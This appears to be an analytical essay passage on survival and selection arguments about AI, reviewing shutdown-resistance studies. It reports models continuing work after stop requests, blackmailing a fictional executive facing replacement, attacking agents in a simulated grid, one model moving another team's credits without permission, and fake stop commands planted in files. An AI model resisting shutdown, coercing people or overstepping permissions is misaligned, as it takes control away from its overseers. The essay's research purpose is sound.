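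The case of GPT-4o comes close to a complete survival argument. The model's warmth made users attached to it, and their protests kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. The trait also carried over to later models. OpenAI (2026) says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. None of this required GPT-4o to plan or to resist being switched off. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

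But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 inherited only the traits that OpenAI decided to copy from GPT-4o. The company could try to reproduce the friendly tone without the flattery, or leave the tone to each user's settings. Researchers could find out whether sycophancy came with the warmth by giving GPT-4o and its successors the same tests.

The protests also failed in the end. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be many people, since 0.1% of 500 million is half a million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt before the retirement. Supporters were still campaigning in October, and one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI did that, GPT-4o could last for as long as anyone was willing to run it.

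Users also object to losing models other than GPT-4o. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes similar complaints that November about the loss of a much later model. This weakens the case that warmth in particular helps a model to last. If users protest whenever a company retires a model they are used to, the protests don't favour warm models over others. To test whether warmth helps, researchers would have to compare how long models of different warmth stayed in service, but there may be too few models, and companies replace them quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1, one of the models that the campaign had shaped, as retired less than a month after GPT-4o.

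### Whether careful companies lose the race

Some forecasters apply survival arguments to AI developers. They argue that a developer that spends months on safety tests will lose customers to one that doesn't, so the developers that remain will be the careless ones. Hendrycks similarly claims that managers have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to businesses that use AI, and think those that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive with those that hand control to AI systems.

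Whether such a forecast matters depends on how much care slows a company's growth. Suppose careful and careless companies each have half the market. If the careless ones grow 2% faster each year, the careful ones' share will take about 110 years to fall to 10%. If they grow 20% faster, it will take 12 years, and if they double in size relative to the careful ones every year, just over three. A forecast for the next decade therefore needs evidence that care slows growth a lot, or that investors abandon a company as soon as it falls slightly behind.

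Carelessness could also spread through imitation, without any company failing. Managers who see a rival skip a test can skip it themselves the following week, long before any careful company goes bankrupt. In that case the cause is managers' expectations, which a law binding every company could change. A company can also copy a rival's safety method as easily as a shortcut.

Some race arguments don't involve selection. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes AI development as a race that no single player can stop. A ban would need the whole world's agreement, but each country and company would gain from having advanced AI. The argument could hold even if every company in the race survived.

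### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich answer the race argument with two industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines compete hard for passengers, who want to arrive safely, so an airline with a bad safety record loses business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

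Early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy for the amount it produces, even counting its accidents and waste. Some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive.

These cases show that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence that competition made it safer, because Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and regulation. A regulator can make every airline adopt a safer practice without waiting for less safe airlines to go bankrupt. Boudry and Friederich expect competition to favour safety only where customers, regulators and courts penalise danger.

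Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known kinds of failure, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could do harm in too many ways to list in advance. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make AI systems selfish, and they argue that a system with many uses will have to pass many kinds of test.

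Aviation and AI also differ in who gets hurt. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and everyone hears about it. El and Zou point out that when AI spreads disinformation, the public usually bears the harm instead of the company that deployed it. Sycophancy may harm the same customers who give the model a thumbs-up. Aviation also had many accidents to learn from, none of which ended the industry. The comparison is therefore most reassuring about harms that are frequent, visible and survivable, and much less reassuring about a single irreversible disaster.

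### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. Workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century. If AI systems did the work instead, companies would have less reason to pay people, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. Companies could also spend their profits influencing politics and public opinion, making the change harder to resist. People might lose control permanently even if no AI system tried to take it.

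Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on a survival argument. They say that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who don't. The argument is most plausible for companies, because companies do go bankrupt and new ones copy the methods of those that succeed. How soon this happens depends on how large an advantage those methods give.

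The argument about culture is more original. An ideology that ruined its community used to disappear with it, which limited how harmful an ideology could become. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could preserve and spread ideas by themselves. This is a good use of selection reasoning because it identifies both a limit on harmful ideologies and what would remove it. It depends on AI systems passing ideas to one another with little human involvement, and on harmful ideas doing well among them.

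Selection among governments is probably too slow to matter. There are only about 200 countries, they rarely disappear, and a new government doesn't reliably copy the most successful old one. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require any country to fail. A government could gradually lose interest in its citizens because it no longer depended on their taxes. That is a claim about incentives, and researchers could look for evidence by comparing countries that rely on oil revenue with countries that tax their workers.

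Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who saw themselves losing power would organise, and the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the process. The objection is fair, since a forecaster also has to consider counterforces. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss people using the state to protect their economic position, but they expect the companies' growing influence to defeat such efforts. The two sides therefore disagree about which feedback would be stronger, and about whether opposition would form while people could still make it effective.

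In the GPT-4o campaign, users organised and reversed a company's decision within a day, which supports Jedlička's view that people don't just watch. But they were demanding to keep an AI system, and Jedlička lists attachment among the social mechanisms that could change the course of events. Public resistance therefore won't necessarily push towards less reliance on AI.

### Selection pressure as another word for demand

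Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also use selection to argue that aligning AI with human interests will be difficult. They expect companies to build AI workers that pursue the welfare of some people over others, and think this will bring such systems into serious conflict with humans. They expect "strong selection pressure to design AI systems that are not indifferent" to humanity, though some systems might be indifferent.

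Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts the prediction but denies that it supports the conclusion drawn from it. An AI system can take sides among people without wanting to destroy them all. Countries favour their own citizens and fight wars, for example, but that alone is little reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. Svarc also argues that if there are incentives to build AI systems that care about human affairs, there should be much stronger incentives to build ones that don't want to destroy us.

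In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer Svarc's other objections but not this one. They point out that countries deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, which might not be true of people and a superintelligent AI system.

In this exchange, "selection pressure" mostly means what buyers and developers would want, which gives a criterion for selection but doesn't describe a process that applies it. Svarc is surely right that nobody wants to buy a system that would destroy humanity. But buyers, like testers, can act only on differences they can see, so demand should remove openly dangerous systems much more reliably than ones whose danger has never been visible.

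The original argument also has a gap, because a company that wants an AI worker to advance its interests doesn't need one that cares about those interests. A system that just followed instructions might do the job equally well, so Hempel's problem of functional equivalents arises again.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI systems may live in hostile conditions, "constantly being destroyed and replaced with better models", and argue that a desire for self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe in those conditions. This is plausible as a claim about how AI systems would plan, but frequent replacement wouldn't by itself make the desire more common.

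## Shutdown resistance as a test case

The running example is the prediction that AI systems will come to resist shutdown because the ones that resist last longer. Since 2025, researchers have tested dozens of models for resistance, and some do resist. That doesn't confirm the survival argument, because selection is only one of at least five possible explanations. To choose among them, we need to know what each predicts when conditions change.

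### Five explanations

| Explanation | Resistance should be common | Resistance should be rare |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the resisters | In later versions, if resisting helped earlier ones to last | In lines of models where resisting never affected what lasted |
| Planning towards a goal | When the model must stay on to reach its goal | When the goal is complete, or another system will complete it |
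| Reward for finishing tasks | Whenever a task looks unfinished, even if nobody needs the result | When the task is done |
| Imitation of human text | When the wording resembles a story about a character in danger | When the same choice appears in dull technical terms |
| Misread instructions | When instructions conflict, or the model can't tell who is giving them | When instructions are clear and come from a known source |

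More than one explanation could be true of the same model. Planning and reward for finishing tasks are especially hard to tell apart, because both predict resistance in the middle of a task. But if the task no longer matters, for example because the customer has cancelled it, a planner should stop, while a model with a trained habit of finishing might carry on.

Training is a selection process, so if models resist shutdown because they were rewarded for finishing tasks, selection still explains the resistance. But the resistance is then a by-product of selection *for* finishing tasks, whereas in the survival argument it spreads because of its own effects.

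### An unfinished list of sums

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

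The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that they should comply even if it interrupted their work, and to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

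The results for o3 and GPT-5 are evidence against a strong desire to survive, because one sentence shouldn't be enough to remove such a desire. Thorstad points out that in the first version of the test, the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Their resistance could therefore come from planning, a habit of finishing tasks, or uncertainty about which instruction mattered more.

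In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind rebuilt Palisade's shutdown test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They applied a stricter standard, counting anything except going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure. With an advance warning similar to Palisade's, Gemini complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained what complying involved, it complied in all 1,000. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with these instructions. The result was the same when the message added that a newer model would replace them and that they would not be kept.

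They also returned to the unclear instructions and moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time. This is their most informative result, because a model that wanted to go on existing would still have had a reason to resist. It weakens the idea of a general survival drive, but it is consistent with both planning and a habit of finishing tasks. Gemini resisted in none of its 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in this test is probably below 0.3%.

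However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade saw more resistance when models were told that they would never run again. Planning could explain this if the models had goals beyond the current task. Imitation could also explain it, because people write a great deal about characters facing death. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's replacement test doesn't rule out a mild preference against permanent shutdown, because their clear instructions may have outweighed it.

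A defender of instrumental convergence can accept nearly all of these results. The thesis doesn't require models to value their own existence, and the models in the maths test seem to avoid interruption so that they can finish a task. On this view, clear instructions give a model a stronger reason to stop but don't remove its reason to continue. Nanda has replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much less worrying than one with goals of its own, because people can tell it that obeying them comes first. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether such instructions will keep working in unforeseen situations than about the maths test.

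### Death and food on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for a survival instinct more directly. They used a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world from the 1990s in which creatures gather food on a grid. Eight models released in 2024 and 2025 took turns controlling the agents. Agents used energy whether they moved or rested, and died when they ran out. They could also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

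In the harshest trial, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50% each. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of runs. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

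These percentages are consistent with six runs per condition, which would mean GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

In another trial, the agents had to cross a poisonous area to fetch treasure, and were told in the instructions that stepping into it would soon kill them. GPT-4o and two other models always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of runs when it was poisonous. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time.

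Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. The game sentence changed the story but not the rules, so its effect gives their explanation some support. But the instructions already mentioned dying and killing, so a model could play its part in the story without any tendency to protect itself from a real shutdown. Planning could also explain the treasure results, since an agent that expects to die on the way may conclude that it can't deliver the treasure.

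The agents in the simulation reproduced, but the offspring ran on the same model as their parents, so there were no inherited differences in the model for selection to favour.

### Playing the part of the old system

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026) gives more direct evidence that text can produce self-preserving behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on answers that argued for its continued operation, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The model then argued the same way in new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. This didn't require a history in which resisting had helped a model to last. However, the researchers chose the training text for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect of ordinary pretraining is.

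Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about replacing one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The systems' test scores were the same both times. Thirteen models changed more than 40% of their decisions when the role changed, favouring whichever system they were playing. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 Chat and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

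Letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered cut its rate from 86% to 42%. If these models were planning to protect themselves, more time to think should have helped them. The drop looks more like playing a part than following a strategy, although a model that reasons for longer may also be more likely to notice that it is being tested. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. In a version of the test with real models and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker models.

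### Changing one condition at a time

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. It tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. Two tasks involved an approaching shutdown, and others involved constraints such as budgets and computing quotas. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

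Each task came in eight versions, so that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could change one condition and keep the rest the same.

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Blocking the approved procedure | +15.7 points |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Describing the task as critical | 0.0 points |
| Adding talk of the agent's existence to a critical task | −0.5 points |
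| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 points |

Dramatic wording made almost no difference here, although imitation predicts that it should matter. Misread instructions can explain part of the effect of vague policies. They can't explain why shortcuts became much more common when the approved procedure stopped working, because the policy still clearly forbade them. Planning and reward for finishing tasks both predict this increase. In most cases Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

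Only some of these shortcuts related to shutdown, so the experiment is better evidence of how models treat obstacles in general than of how they treat shutdown. Models also responded differently to the same obstacle. When the approved procedure couldn't complete a budget task, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits without permission, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

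### The newest shutdown tests

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a much larger test of shutdown itself. They took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop at some point, and recorded how a model responded. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their real operator.

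When Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in records of real developers' conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three. These rates are far below the 88% to 95% that Palisade found in 2025, but we can't treat the difference as a trend because the first version of Palisade's test only announced that a shutdown would happen.

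Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures, and separately hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. The table shows results for the programming tasks with the most resistance.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
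| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 obeyed every request to stop when it could check the source and ignored nearly all the fakes, so distrust explains its behaviour better than self-preservation does. It looks resistant if we see only the middle column. An agent that stopped whenever it found an instruction to stop in a file would be easy to sabotage.

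Doubt about the source of a request can't explain every failure. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and still asked for a delay, because it had finished its work but not submitted it. Another request mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, and Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

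Models complied most often when the request to stop included the information that the customer had cancelled the task. In the developers' conversations, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop at once. Planning explains the gap well, because there is nothing to gain by continuing a cancelled task. Misreading is an unlikely explanation, since a plain request is at least as clear. A blind habit of finishing doesn't explain the gap well either, since the work was equally unfinished in both cases. However, Qwen accounted for nearly all the failures on plain requests, so the planning explanation may apply to only one model.

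The measured rate of shutdown resistance still depends heavily on the choice of test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testing organisation Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, without added guardrails, interfered with shutdown in 40% of relevant tests. Biyani and colleagues found a rate of at most 8.5% for a model of the same name when it could check signatures.

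IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from real use in which an internal OpenAI model, while assisting a researcher, read that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key, and moved its work to the new system once it had the key. This looks like planning, and it also illustrates Hempel's problem of functional equivalents, because handover notes and resistance can both keep work going. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour wasn't misalignment, but that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

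### From a maths test to a catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad asks whether any of this supports a much larger claim, that it is hard to design a capable agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. He examines two informal arguments for that claim.

The first is the argument from instrumental convergence. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once. Avoiding shutdown might help it finish its work but conflict with its respect for what people want, so the argument needs assumptions about all of an agent's goals and how it weighs them. The argument also has to cover cases in which continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would thwart many of the goals an agent might have, so the argument works only if agents care little about human welfare or would sacrifice it for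 something else.

Being asked to stop can also change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. An urgent request is evidence that something is going wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the outcome a further reason to comply.

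The second argument is empirical and starts from resistance in current systems. The first inference from this is that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene, and the second is that some will resist even when the result would be catastrophic. Thorstad expects little dispute about the first inference but wants much more evidence for the second than Palisade's test provides. No model in that test could cause serious harm, there was only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained when models were told to comply came from Grok 4. Clearer instructions also removed the resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test.

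The later experiments provide some of the variety he asked for. Several models from different companies sometimes keep working after a clear and verified request to stop, though usually at low rates. The experiments don't provide the evidence about high stakes that he also wanted, and it is hard to see how any safe experiment could.

That difficulty is a reason for caution as well as doubt. Thorstad is right that someone who predicts catastrophic resistance has to support the prediction. But Tarsney's point about developers also applies, because they need to be confident before release that a powerful system will stop when asked. Even low rates of resistance can matter, since a model that ignored 0.3% of requests would ignore 3,000 out of a million.

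The tests may also miss the most worrying kinds of resistance. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test covers only goals that models receive in their instructions, and that goals acquired in training might make a model more resistant. The tests would also give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop.

Unfinished work doesn't explain every result, either. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and several models tried to blackmail the executive. Most still did so when the replacement had the same goals and the model had no assigned goal to protect. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The models may also have been imitating fiction, since the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller.

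### Separating selection from planning

These experiments cannot show selection for resistance, because resisting shutdown did not make anyone or any process more likely to keep or copy a model. The resistance rates, whether high or low, show only the variation that selection would need.

To test the effect of selection, researchers would have to control which variants of a model are copied. They could create several populations of slightly different variants of a small model in a sealed simulation. Each variant would work on harmless tasks and sometimes receive a clear request to stop. In half of the populations, the researchers would make twice as many copies of variants that carried on as of those that stopped. In the other half, they would copy variants at random. As in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the models would never learn the copying rule or remember earlier rounds,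 so they couldn't plan to be copied.

Suppose 10% of the variants resist at first, 90% of a resister's copies also resist, and no copies of other variants do. After five generations, the resisters' share should rise to about 58% in the selected populations and fall to an average of about 6% in the random ones. If resistance came from planning alone, it should be present from the first generation and depend on whether staying on helps with the task, with no such gap between the populations.

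To test for planning, the researchers would tell some variants in every generation that another system would finish the task if they stopped. There are three results to look for:

- Resistance becomes more common only in the selected populations, and continues even when another system would finish the task. Selection has then spread a habit.
- Resistance becomes more common only in the selected populations, but disappears when another system would finish the task. Selection has then favoured variants that plan, or that give more weight to their task.
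- Resistance is equally common in both kinds of population and depends on whether it is useful. Planning then explains it without selection.

The researchers would need perhaps ten populations of each kind, because a single pair could differ because of drift, as may have happened with Belyaev's tame foxes and the unselected farm foxes.

This would show what selection for resistance can do, but not whether AI companies are selecting for it. Finding that out would require applying Kincaid's test to successive versions of a company's AI system, including unreleased candidates. If the company usually drops versions that resist shutdown, it is selecting against resistance, or at least against the resistance its tests can detect.
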